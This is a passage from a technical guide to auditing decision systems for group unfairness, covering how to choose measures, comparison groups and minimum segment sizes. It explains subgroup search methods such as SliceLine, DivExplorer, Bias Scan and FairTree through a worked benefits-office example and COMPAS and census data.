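The best guide to the measure is what people do with the score. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, which presents an audit procedure for clinical risk models, work this out for three hospital decisions:

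| Score | What staff do with it | Measure to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Arrange home nursing and follow-up for high-risk patients | False negative rate, because a missed patient goes home without support |
| Sepsis warning | Examine the patient at once and start treatment | False negative rate at a fixed rate of alarms, because too many alarms lead staff to ignore them |
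| Death in hospital | Allocate intensive care and discuss treatment goals with families | Calibration in each group, because staff use the probability itself |

The tests of the procedure used synthetic patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, so the results describe the audit method and not the treatment of any real group. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. A hospital that tracked only calibration would have counted some runs as successes even though the gap in error rates had not narrowed.

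### Which attributes to search

The narrowest option is to search only groups defined by protected attributes and their combinations. Any harm the program finds then affects a legally recognised group, and the number of combinations stays manageable. But the search can't find the previous section's example of job applicants with a two-year employment gap.

A second option is to choose one protected group and search the other columns for the circumstances in which it fares worst. Boxer and colleagues did this for Black defendants in the COMPAS data. The false positive rate was 42% for Black defendants and 20% for everyone else, and the gap was wider among men, at 44% and 19%. The same method can return a context such as a type of charge, which a grid of protected categories would not include. The auditor must still name the protected group and have records of who belongs to it, and the law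 may restrict keeping such records when the data is sensitive.

Searching every recorded characteristic doesn't require such a guess, and it can find harm to groups that aren't listed in any law. But it also returns segments such as "more than five earlier offences", where a disparity may reflect a real difference in risk rather than mistreatment. Each extra column also multiplies the number of groups, so an auditor has reason to leave out columns that could never lead to action.

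### The comparison group and the smallest segment

The comparison group determines what a gap means. Suppose the benefits office wrongly flags 16% of part-time workers under 25, 15% of older part-time workers and 10% of claimants overall. The younger part-time workers are 6 points worse off than claimants overall but only 1 point worse off than older part-time workers, so working hours account for more of the harm than age does. Comparing a segment with everyone else shows whether it is badly off. To help isolate the effect of one attribute, an auditor can compare the segment with similar people outside the protected group. New York's hiring rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, which exaggerates gaps when that group is small and its high rate is due to luck.

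Some audits compare only people with the same legitimate risk factors. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every insurer charged between $34 and $158 a year more in minority postcodes than in White postcodes of comparable risk. The data described postcodes, not individual drivers, so the paper presents this result as an illustration of its method. The contested step in any such audit is deciding which factors are legitimate. If the auditor adjusts for a factor that is a proxy for race, the audit hides part of the disparity.

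The minimum segment size follows from the smallest gap worth finding. Comparing a small segment with a much larger population, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ around a rate $p$ if the segment contains about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people who count towards the rate. To detect a 5-point gap in a false positive rate of 10%, the office needs 282 honest claimants. For the same gap in a false negative rate of 40%, it needs 753 people with incorrect claims, and at a base rate of 10% that means a segment of about 7,500 claimants. These figures are for one group chosen in advance, and a search needs more.

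Roy and colleagues ran into this problem. The largest error-rate gaps in their data were between combinations of race and insurance status, but the smallest combination contained, on average, three patients with the disease. They had not fixed a minimum size beforehand, so they left these groups untested. A high minimum, however, leaves small minorities out of the search.

### Counting the groups a search can return

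Suppose the office records sex (2 values), household type (5), working hours (4), age band (10) and region (8). In the simplest search class, each rule fixes some of these attributes to single values, as in "part-time and aged 18 to 21", and leaves the others open. Attributes of these sizes give 8,910 rules, as calculated in the previous section. Excluding the rule that covers everybody leaves 8,909 groups. If a rule may fix at most two attributes, only 345 groups remain, all of them easy to describe.

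Single values can split a harmed group. If the model treats people badly in three neighbouring age bands, the search finds three small groups instead of one large one. A richer class lets a rule accept any set of values for each attribute, such as "region 2, 5 or 7". An attribute with $k$ values has $2^k - 1$ such sets, not counting the empty one, and Menghani and colleagues multiply these numbers to count the groups:

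$$3 \times 31 \times 15 \times 1{,}023 \times 255 = 363{,}906{,}675$$

Most of these 364 million rules are hard to interpret because they combine values that have nothing in common. The auditor can reduce the number by allowing only unbroken ranges of values for ordered attributes. Ten age bands form 55 such ranges, compared with 1,023 sets, which reduces the total to about 20 million.

Counting the groups doesn't work when the class is infinite, for example when a rule can cut age at any point or a trained model draws the boundary. Statisticians then measure the richness of the class by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of people for which every possible selection, from nobody to everybody, matches the members of some group in the class.

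The rules "older than $t$" have VC dimension 1, because with two claimants aged 30 and 50, no such rule picks out the 30-year-old alone. The rules "aged between $a$ and $b$" have dimension 2. They can pick out either claimant, both or neither, but with three people aged 30, 40 and 50, no range includes the youngest and the oldest without the one in between. Rules that divide a chart of age against income with a straight line have dimension 3.

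An infinite class with a low dimension can form only a limited number of different groups among real people. Among 100 claimants of different ages, age ranges form 5,051 groups, counting the empty one, while the number of all possible groups has 31 digits. Finite classes also have a dimension, which is at most $\log_2 N$ for a class of $N$ groups. That limit is 13 for the 8,909 groups and 28 for the 364 million. Large neural networks can have dimensions in the thousands or more. An auditor needs more data to trust the results of searching a richer class.

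### What to write down before the search

Fixing the other choices in advance, like fixing the list of groups, makes an audit harder to manipulate. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes people who try one measure after another and report only the one they like. The paper points to a defence used in science, which is to register the plan with a neutral party first.

For the benefits office, such a plan might read:

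| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure and outcome | False positive rate, using claims checked by hand |
| Tolerance | 5 percentage points |
| Attributes | Sex, household type, working hours, age band, region |
| Comparison group | All honest claimants outside the segment |
| Minimum size | 300 honest claimants |
| Search class | One value each for at most two attributes (345 groups) |
| Not tested | Ethnicity and disability, which the office does not record |

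The plan also needs a rule for reaching a verdict. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags a group only if a test rejects the hypothesis that its disparity is within the tolerance. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: pass, fail and, when the sample is too small to decide, insufficient information. A system passes only if there is positive evidence that the disparity is within the tolerance.

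Recent projects show how to make the commitment checkable. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models, has a public registration dated 29 October 2026 that lists its hypotheses and what it will not test. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) uses the dated history of its project files to separate analyses planned before any run from those planned after earlier results. An auditor who changes the plan midway can record the date of each change, so that readers know which choices were made after looking at the data.

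## Searching combinations of recorded attributes

Once the plan is written down, a program can search for the group that fares worst. The methods in this section build groups from the recorded columns, so they return readable rules, such as "part-time and under 35". Lattice searches add one condition at a time, subset scans revise the accepted values of one attribute at a time, and tree methods repeatedly split the population in two.

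A small data set can show how each works. Suppose the benefits office has checked the claims of 2,400 honest people, 200 for each combination of age band and working hours. The table shows how many of them the model wrongly flagged.

| Age | Full-time | Part-time | Not working | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 18 | 44 | 22 | 84 of 600 (14%) |
| 25 to 34 | 16 | 40 | 20 | 76 of 600 (12.7%) |
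| 35 to 49 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 56 of 600 (9.3%) |
| 50 and over | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| All | 58 of 800 (7.3%) | 112 of 800 (14%) | 70 of 800 (8.8%) | 240 of 2,400 (10%) |

Part-time workers under 35 fare worst. The model wrongly flags 84 of these 400 people, or 21%.

### Lattice search

A lattice is a diagram of groups arranged by the number of conditions in their rules. The top level holds everyone, the second holds groups with one condition, such as "part-time", and the third holds groups with two, such as "part-time and aged 18 to 24". Each group connects to the larger groups that contain it. The example has 19 groups below the top level, seven with one condition and 12 with two. Real data can produce millions, so lattice methods differ mainly in which groups they skip.

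Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, presented an early method called Slice Finder. For each group $S$, it compares the average error $\bar e_S$ with the average error $\bar e_{S'}$ among everyone else, and divides the difference by the typical spread of individual errors:

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(\bar e_S - \bar e_{S'})}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

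The result is the effect size. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The user sets a minimum effect size and the number of groups to return, and the search then runs as follows:

1. Compute the effect size of every group with one condition.
2. Take those above the minimum, largest group first, and test whether each gap is statistically significant.
3. Return the groups that pass, and do not divide them further.
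4. Add one condition to each of the remaining groups, leave out any new group that lies inside one already returned, and repeat.

In the example, the error is 1 for a wrongly flagged person and 0 for anyone else. The effect size is 0.19 for part-time workers and 0.17 for people aged 18 to 24. If the minimum effect size is 0.15, Slice Finder returns these two groups and does not search their subgroups, so the auditor would not learn that the model flags only 4% of part-time workers aged 50 and over. If the minimum is raised slightly to 0.2, no group defined by one condition qualifies, so the search continues and returns two narrower groups instead: part-time workers aged 18 to 24 (0.37) and part-time workers aged 25 to 34 (0.31).

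Chung and colleagues stop at the broad groups because short rules are easier to understand and large groups affect overall performance more. But an auditor looking for the people treated worst may need the narrower group.

#### A score that makes skipping safe

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced the stopping rule with a single score that weighs a group's error against its size:

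$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average error for everyone, $n$ is the number of people and $|S|$ is the size of the group. The first term raises the score of groups with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small groups. The user chooses the weight $\alpha$, up to 1. The whole population always scores zero, and SliceLine returns only groups that score above zero.

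Most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments use $\alpha = 0.95$. With that weight, part-time workers score $0.95 \times 0.4 - 0.05 \times 2 = 0.28$. Part-time workers aged 18 to 24 make up a twelfth of the data but have 2.2 times the average error, so they rank first with a score of $0.95 \times 1.2 - 0.05 \times 11 = 0.59$.

The result depends heavily on the weight. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the same group scores −4.9 and every other group also scores below zero, so the search returns nothing. An auditor who used that weight could wrongly conclude that the system harms no subgroup.

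Adding a condition to a group can only remove people, so the new group cannot have more members or more total errors than the old one, although its error rate can be higher. SliceLine uses this to set an upper limit on the score of any group not yet counted, which lets it skip groups safely.

Suppose the smallest group worth testing has 200 members. People aged 50 and over account for 24 wrongful flags. In the worst case, a group within this band has 200 members and all 24 flags, a rate of 12%. Its score would be $0.95 \times 0.2 - 0.05 \times 11 = -0.36$. Because this is below zero, the program can discard all three combinations of this age band with working hours, and any group formed by adding more attributes to them. It also discards a group if its upper limit is no better than the lowest score on the current list of top groups. Neither step can remove a group that belongs on the final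 list, so the result is exact for the chosen score, minimum size and bands.

Sagadeeva and Boehm tested the speed of this approach on several data sets. One was Adult Census, a public set of US census records that researchers use to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Searching 32,561 records took 5.6 seconds with rules of up to three conditions, and never more than 68 seconds with no limit on the number of conditions. The search was harder on data sets where many columns carried overlapping information. Long rules still described large groups in those data sets, so the program could skip little and the researchers had to stop at three or four conditions.

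#### Reporting every large group

*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) introduced a third approach, DivExplorer, which skips only groups below a minimum size. It computes the disparity of every other group, because a group's own disparity does not show whether its subgroups do better or worse. The paper uses the term "divergence" for disparity, the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. In the example, DivExplorer would list all 19 groups.

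The full list shows how each condition changes the result. Part-time workers have a divergence of +4 points, but adding "aged 50 and over" changes it to −6. Pastor and colleagues call such a condition corrective because it reduces the divergence of the groups it is added to. Slice Finder, with the lower minimum, would not have reached this combination.

DivExplorer also divides a group's divergence among its conditions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the people who produced it. The rule adds the conditions in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Part-time workers aged 25 to 34 have a divergence of 10 points. Working hours contribute 4 points if added first and 7.3 if added after age, for an average of 5.7. Age contributes the remaining 4.3. These shares summarize the data and don't identify causes. They could be the same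 if the model ignored working hours and relied on a correlated column instead.

Pastor and colleagues applied DivExplorer to COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The overall false positive rate was 8.8%. It was 15% for African-American men, 26.7% for those among them with more than three earlier offences, and 30.8% for those who were also aged 25 to 45. Of the four attributes defining this last group, the number of earlier offences contributed most to the difference from the overall rate, followed by race, while sex added little. For African-American men with no earlier offences, the rate was 9.7%, close to the overall rate. False negatives were most common among White defendants over 45. COMPAS gave a low score to 92.9% of those in this group who went on to reoffend, compared with 69.8% of all reoffenders.

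Part of the gap for African-American men may reflect a difference in base rates, as the previous section explained. But whatever the cause, African-American men who did not reoffend were wrongly labelled more often than other defendants who did not reoffend.

Slice Finder's results on Adult Census, from 2018, are harder to connect to harm. Chung and colleagues trained a model on the data and searched for groups with high log loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions. The first five groups were:

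| Group | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married, living with spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husbands | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wives | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of exactly $3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of exactly $4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

The first three groups overlap almost completely, since husbands and wives are married. Slice Finder removes a group if a shorter rule already covers it, but it does not detect when two columns describe the same people. The log loss was also higher for men (0.41) than for women (0.22). Chung and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of discrimination, which is doubtful because a high average loss does not establish harm, as explained in the previous section.

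#### Where the bands begin and end

All three methods need columns with a limited number of values, so someone has to cut age or income into bands before the search starts. Pastor and colleagues point out that splitting a band with a disparity leaves at least one part with a disparity at least as large, because the band's rate is the average of its parts. But narrow bands also create small groups. If the office split the band from 18 to 24 into two equal parts, each would contain 100 part-time workers. With a minimum group size of 200, the search would drop both and miss the worst-treated group in the data.

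*A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) addresses this problem with a successor called H-DivExplorer. It first builds a small tree for each numeric column, choosing cuts that separate high rates from low ones. In the COMPAS data, the tree for earlier offences first separates defendants with up to three from those with more, and later divides the second group at eight. The search can then use any range in the tree, wide or narrow.

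The choice of band made a large difference. The false positive rate was 21.9% for defendants with more than three earlier offences and 38.4% for those with more than eight. Defendants under 27 with more than eight made up only about 1% of the data set, so a search restricted to narrow bands would have dropped them. H-DivExplorer could use the wider band and combine "under 27" with "more than three", a subgroup that covered 5% of the data and had a false positive rate of 37.7%.

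The paper compares three ways of cutting the columns. The figures are the largest divergence that each found in the false positive rate.

| Minimum share of the data | Bands set by hand | Narrowest bands from the trees | All bands from the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.0 points | 36.3 points | 37.8 points |
| 2.5% | 29.2 points | 59.0 points | 62.1 points |
| 1% | 61.8 points | 66.2 points | 74.5 points |

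At the 5% and 2.5% minimums, most of the improvement came from using the data to choose the cuts, and the nested bands added little more. The gains are less certain than they look because cuts chosen to separate high rates from low ones will also follow chance differences, and the last row describes groups of only about 120 people. Auditors would have to test such groups on other records before relying on the figures. The false positive rates also cannot be compared with those Boxer and colleagues found for COMPAS, because H-DivExplorer's tests counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, while Boxer and colleagues counted scores of 5 and above.

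Lattice searches can find the cancellation pattern described by Kearns and colleagues, in which a classifier accepts all Black men and White women but no Black women or White men. These searches form the group "Black and female" even though neither condition shows a gap by itself. An optional shortcut in H-DivExplorer combines only conditions that each raise the rate on their own, so it would miss a pure cancellation pattern, where no single condition does. The shortcut made the search up to 117 times faster and rarely changed the largest divergence found.

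SliceLine and DivExplorer are also limited to rules with one value or band per attribute. In the example, they report part-time workers aged 18 to 24 and those aged 25 to 34 as separate groups, without joining them into "part-time and under 35".

### Subset scanning

A subset scan can define a subgroup by any set of values for each attribute, so it can join groups that differ in those values. The number of possible sets grows quickly, as the previous section showed, but the scan avoids trying them all by using a score that makes the best set for one attribute easy to find.

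Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, introduced this approach to audits as Bias Scan. It starts from a prediction for each person, $\hat p_i$, and the actual result, $y_i$, which is 1 or 0. The scan asks how much better the data fit if the true odds in group $S$ were $q$ times the predicted odds. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) The score is the logarithm of that improvement, using the value of $q$ that fits best:

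$$F(S) = \max_q \sum_{i \in S} \left[\, y_i \log q - \log(1 - \hat p_i + q\,\hat p_i) \right]$$

If the predictions are right on average, the best $q$ is 1 and the score is zero. The score rises with the size of the error and the number of people affected, so a group does not rank first merely because it is tiny.

Zhang and Neill used the formula to check risk predictions against outcomes. It also works for false positive rates if $y_i$ is 1 for each honest person the model flagged and $\hat p_i$ is the rate expected under equal treatment, which is 10% in the example. Part-time workers aged 18 to 24 score 12.4, and those aged 25 to 34 score 8.9. The two groups combined score 21.1, and their odds of a wrongful flag are about 2.4 times the expected odds. Adding part-time workers aged 35 to 49 lowers the score to 15.0, because the model flags them at the ordinary rate.

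#### Finding the best set of values

The score is a sum over people, so when $q$ is fixed, each age band's contribution doesn't depend on which other bands the group includes. The best set for that $q$ contains exactly the bands with a positive contribution.

The scan does not know the best $q$ in advance, but it needs to check only a few ranges. Among part-time workers, and looking only for rates that are too high ($q$ above 1), the contributions are:

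| Age band | Wrongly flagged | Values of $q$ with a positive contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 22% | 1 to 5.6 |
| 25 to 34 | 20% | 1 to 4.5 |
| 35 to 49 | 10% | none |
| 50 and over | 4% | none |

The best set contains the two youngest bands for any $q$ between 1 and 4.5, and only the youngest band for $q$ between 4.5 and 5.6. The program therefore scores only two sets instead of all 15, and it picks the first, which scores 21.1 against 12.4 for the second. When everyone has the same expected rate, as here, this is the same as ranking the bands from worst to best and adding them in that order. When expected rates differ, the program sorts the end points of the ranges instead. An attribute with $k$ values requires at most $2k - 1$ sets, so ten age bands need at most 19.

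#### Moving from one attribute to the next

This step finds the best values of one attribute while the others stay fixed. To search several attributes, the scan takes them in turn:

1. Start with a group that includes every value of every attribute.
2. Choose an attribute at random, allow all its values again, and find the best set given the current choices for the others.
3. Repeat with the other attributes until no change raises the score.
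4. Start again from a randomly chosen group, many times over, and keep the best result from all the runs.

In the example, suppose the scan starts with working hours. It keeps only part-time workers, who score 6.4. It then moves to age and keeps the two youngest bands, which raises the score to 21.1. Going back to working hours changes nothing, so the run ends with "part-time and under 35".

A run can also end too early, at a group that no change to a single attribute can improve, even though changing two at once would help. In Kearns and colleagues' cancellation pattern, a run that starts from everyone finds a 50% rejection rate for each race and each sex, so no choice raises the score and the run stops at zero. A run that starts from women and then looks at race finds that the classifier rejects all Black women and no White women, and it keeps the Black women. Boxer and colleagues used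 500 runs on the COMPAS data. More runs make a miss less likely but cannot rule it out, and a run is less likely to start where it can find a pattern that appears only when several attributes take particular values.

#### What scans found in COMPAS and credit data

In work from 2016 and 2017, Zhang and Neill converted COMPAS scores into probabilities and compared them with whether 6,172 defendants reoffended within two years. The scan first found that the scores gave too little weight to criminal history. Among defendants with more than five earlier offences, 72% reoffended, compared with a predicted 60%, while among those with none, 29% reoffended, compared with a predicted 38%.

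After adjusting the predictions for earlier offences, the researchers ran the scan again and found that the predictions were too low for men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% actual) and too high for a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanours, which are less serious crimes (38% predicted, 21% actual). The scan found no significant error along racial lines, which is compatible with a racial gap in false positive rates, as the previous section explained.

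The group of women deserves some suspicion because its rule includes only those with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason why the predictions should fail at those scores and not at 4, 5, 7 or 8. A search that can choose any set of values may choose the ones that happened to look bad in this sample. Zhang and Neill had already added a penalty for complicated sets to the scan, which reduced the number of attributes in this rule from five to three, but the odd list of scores remained.

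They also scanned a model that they had trained to predict serious late payment on loans. It overstated the risk for 825 borrowers who used more than 15% of their credit limit and had been late by one, two and three months on separate occasions. The model predicted that 90% would fall seriously behind, and 79% did. A lender who used the model to single out the riskiest 1% of customers would have listed 496 people, 470 of them from this group. If the overstatement had been corrected, only 286 people from the group would have been on the list.

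When Zhang and Neill held back half of each data set, the significant groups showed smaller errors in the held-back half, though in the same direction. An auditor should expect this because the search picks groups partly because chance enlarged their errors in the data it searched.

#### Comparing a group with similar people outside it

Bias Scan compares the predictions for a group with that group's outcomes, so it does not show whether Black women, for instance, fare worse than comparable women who are not Black. Boxer and colleagues built their conditional scan, which searches within one protected group, to detect such differences.

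For false positive rates, the method keeps only people who did not have the outcome the system predicts, and estimates how often the system would have flagged each protected person if group membership made no difference. It first uses the other columns to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the protected group, then gives more weight to nonmembers who resemble members. A nonmember with an 80% estimated probability of membership gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.25. The method fits a model to the weighted nonmembers, uses it to estimate the expected rate for each protected person, and runs the scan as before with those rates in place of $\hat p_i$.

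The COMPAS results in the previous section came from this method. It found a racial gap in false positive rates, but no group of Black defendants whose reoffending differed significantly from that of other people with similar scores. The scores were about right for older defendants as a whole, so an audit that checked calibration only by age would have missed the older men with few earlier offences.

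The results depend on the estimated expected rates. If the model for outsiders leaves out an important factor, or gets the shape of its effect wrong, the scan can report that mistake as a disparity. Boxer and colleagues advise users to check these estimates before trusting the groups. Both scans also need numeric columns cut into bands, a weakness they share with lattice searches.

### Trees that split the population

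Tree methods can work with exact ages and hours. A tree splits people into two groups where the model's errors change most, then splits each group the same way until it finds no further significant change. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017) used such trees to find groups for which two models differed on a fairness measure, such as the false positive rate. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) audits a single model and adapts a technique that test designers use to check whether exam questions are unfair to some groups.

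For a numeric attribute such as age, FairTree puts people in order from youngest to oldest. It computes each person's error $R$, which is the prediction minus the true value, and keeps a running total of how far the errors exceed their overall average $\bar R$. After the first $k$ people, the statistic is

$$W(k) = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(R_{(i)} - \bar R\right)$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. If age makes no difference, positive and negative terms mix and the total wanders near zero. If the model treats younger people worse, the total climbs while the program counts them and falls back to zero as it counts the rest.

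In the benefits example, an honest person's error is 1 if the model flagged them and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3, and $0.3 \times \sqrt{2{,}400}$ is 14.7.

| People counted so far | Flags | Flags expected at 10% | Difference | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 84 | 60 | +24 | 1.63 |
| Under 35 | 160 | 120 | +40 | 2.72 |
| Under 50 | 216 | 180 | +36 | 2.45 |
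| Everyone | 240 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

FairTree takes the largest distance from zero. Under equal treatment, and in a large sample, this exceeds 1.358 only 5% of the time. That limit already allows for the peak occurring at any age, so the auditor needs no further correction for considering every possible cut. If the flags are spread evenly within each band, the peak here is 2.72, at age 35, which suggests a cut there without anyone having to choose bands.

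Categories such as type of work have no natural order, so FairTree uses half of the data to rank them by average error and the other half to run the test. In the example, if both halves have the same rates as the whole, the test statistic for working hours is 1.54. FairTree raises the limit when it tests several attributes, to about 1.48 for two. Both attributes exceed this limit, but age gives the stronger result, so the tree splits at 35 first. Among people under 35, the statistic for working hours is 1.84, and the tree separates part-time workers from the rest. The older branch splits again at age 50. One of the final groups is "under 35 and part-time", with a rate of 21%.

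#### Systematic error and unreliability

FairTree runs a second test to separate unreliable predictions from systematic errors. Suppose a program grades essays out of 100. If it marks every non-native speaker five points too low, the error is systematic, and the first test detects it. If it instead marks half of them ten points too high and half ten points too low, their average error is zero, but their grades are unreliable. The second test subtracts the average error, squares what remains and applies the same running total, so it detects a change in the spread of the errors.

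The distinction helps an operator choose a remedy. Adjusting the model might correct a systematic error, while unreliable predictions often mean that the model had too little good data about the group. For yes-or-no decisions, however, the second test adds little, because the spread of a flag with rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so a group with a different flag rate usually has a different spread. The distinction is more useful for grades, prices and risk scores.

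Debelak demonstrated FairTree on Adult Census data with a model that predicted income correctly for 85.5% of people. Debelak had added a constant error to the predictions for people under 25 and random noise to those for people working more than 55 hours a week. FairTree detected both, but labelled each as a mixture of systematic error and unreliability, probably because minor deviations become statistically significant in a sample of about 9,000. The only problem it found that Debelak had not added was that the model's errors also changed with years of education. It did not flag a column of shuffled ages, which could have no real connection to the errors. When Debelak replaced exact ages with ten-year bands, FairTree put the break at 35 instead of 25, because one band mixed people with and without the added error.

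#### What a tree cannot see

A tree chooses each split greedily, looking at one attribute at a time without considering later splits, so it misses Kearns and colleagues' cancellation pattern. The classifier accepts 50% of men and 50% of women, so the running total for sex is zero wherever the tree could split. The same is true for race. The tree finds no significant attribute, stops at the first step and reports no disparity, although the classifier rejects every Black woman. Unlike a subset scan, it makes no random restarts that might find this group later.

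Partial versions of the pattern are easier to detect. In one of Debelak's simulations, a grading program penalised only boys who wrote on one topic. This left boys with worse results on average, and FairTree found the problem in every simulated data set. A tree therefore fails only when the opposite errors balance so closely that no attribute shows a gap on its own.

Trees also cannot return overlapping groups. If the first split is at age 35, every later group lies on one side of it, so a harm to part-time workers of all ages would appear as two findings. Repeated splitting can also leave very small groups. In Chung and colleagues' 2018 tests, a tree version of Slice Finder was run on Adult Census, and two of its first five groups had seven and five members. FairTree's main version requires at least ten members per group, far fewer than the 282 honest claimants the benefits office would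 need to detect a gap of 5 percentage points.

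## Training a model to find the worst-treated group

An auditor can also search for harmed groups by training a second model to predict the decision system's output from people's protected attributes. If age and working hours help to predict whom the system wrongly flags, the people the second model predicts will be flagged form a group with a disparity. This group can depend on a weighted sum of many attributes instead of a short rule. The attributes can include exact ages and incomes, which lattice searches and subset scans first have to cut into bands.

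### Size times disparity

Kearns and colleagues developed the theory of this approach in the paper that introduced fairness gerrymandering. They begin with a search class whose groups follow rules on protected attributes. The auditor needs those attributes, the decisions and the true outcomes, but does not have to know which other data the system uses. For false positive rates, a system is fair at tolerance $\gamma$ if every group $g$ in the class satisfies

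$$P(g=1,\,Y=0) \times |FPR(g) - FPR| \;\le\; \gamma$$

The first factor is the group's size, counting only members without the predicted outcome, such as honest claimants. When the audit compares selection rates, the size includes all members. The second factor is the group's disparity, whether it favors or harms the group.

The previous section's data set contains 2,400 honest claimants, 10% of them wrongly flagged. Treating them as the whole population gives these products:

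| Group | Size | False positive rate | Disparity | Size × disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time, under 35 | 16.7% | 21% | +11 points | 0.0183 |
| Under 35 | 50% | 13.3% | +3.3 points | 0.0167 |
| 50 and over | 25% | 4% | −6 points | 0.0150 |
| Part-time | 33.3% | 14% | +4 points | 0.0133 |
| Part-time, 18 to 24 | 8.3% | 22% | +12 points | 0.0100 |

The product is a group's excess flags divided by the number of people in the data. Part-time workers under 35 received 84 flags, 44 more than they would at the overall rate, so their product is 44/2,400, or 0.0183. The product therefore measures how much of the harm falls on a group, not how badly its members fare. Part-time workers aged 18 to 24 have the highest rate in the table but the lowest product.

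### What the size weighting permits

A tolerance of 0.005 allows any group five extra flags for every 1,000 people in the whole data set. For a small group, that can be a very large disparity:

| Group's share of the population | Largest disparity allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5% or less | No limit |

A system that wrongly flags 10% of people overall could pass an audit even if it wrongly flags 60% of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

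Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can measure rates in very small groups reliably. In a sample of 10,000 honest people, a group of 1% has 100 members, and a false positive rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Multiplying the rate by the group's 1% share reduces the standard error to 0.0003, well below the tolerance. They prove that a large enough sample gives accurate estimates of these products for every group in the class at once. The required sample size grows with the VC dimension of the class but does not depend on how small the groups are.

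*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) defends the same weighting with an extreme case. If an algorithm divides people evenly between two clusters, a subgroup of one person lies entirely in one of them. Without the weighting, that one person could determine the worst gap in the data, however good the clustering is overall.

Critics object that the weighting gives the least protection to the people most likely to be overlooked. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that the requirement loosens as the group gets smaller. Gohar and Cheng, whom Ferrara and colleagues quote, warn that it may not protect small subgroups even from severe unfairness. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) adds that decision makers may find a limit on the product hard to interpret. In its example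 with 991 groups, the larger groups tend to determine the result, even though they can make up very little of the population.

Another way to handle small groups is to set a minimum size. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) describes this as another kind of weighting, which counts every group above the minimum fully and ignores the rest. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) also considers only groups that are not too small. A minimum of 1% would fully protect a group of that size but give no protection to one of 0.9%. The significance test from Ferrara and colleagues instead adjusts to each group's size, so it can flag a small group if the disparity is large enough.

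The product of a group's size and its disparity helps auditors find where most of the harm falls, but it is a poor guide to which group is treated worst. An auditor who uses it should therefore also report each group's size and disparity separately.

### From predicting decisions to finding groups

Suppose a system flags 500 of 1,000 honest people, including 140 of the 200 members of one group, or 70%. A rule that predicts "flagged" for every member of the group and "not flagged" for everyone else is right about the 140 flagged members and the 440 people outside the group whom the system did not flag. It is therefore right about 580 of the 1,000 people, or 58%, while a rule unrelated to the decisions would be right about 50% of the time.

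The group's size is 0.2 and its disparity is 0.2, so their product is 0.04. The prediction's advantage over chance is 0.08, twice that product.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose the auditor knows of no such group but trains a model that predicts the flags with 58% accuracy. The people for whom it predicts a flag must then form a group with a product of 0.04. If the model is right only 42% of the time, reversing all its predictions makes it right 58% of the time.

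Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, give an identity that holds for any flag rate. If $D=1$ stands for a flag and $g=1$ for membership of the group, the share of correct predictions is

$$P(D=g) = \underbrace{P(D=1)P(g=1) + P(D=0)P(g=0)}_{\text{expected by chance}} + 2\,P(g=1)\,\big[P(D=1 \mid g=1) - P(D=1)\big]$$

The last term is twice the group's size times its disparity, with a plus sign if the system flags the group too often and a minus sign if too rarely. For false positive rates, the auditor applies the formula only to honest people.

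When flags are rare, accuracy alone is a poor guide. At the benefits office, predicting that the model flags nobody is right for 90% of honest claimants but identifies no group. Predicting a flag for part-time workers under 35 is right for only 80.3%. But a randomly chosen group of that size would give 76.7% on average, and the 3.7-point advantage over that baseline is again twice the product, 0.0183.

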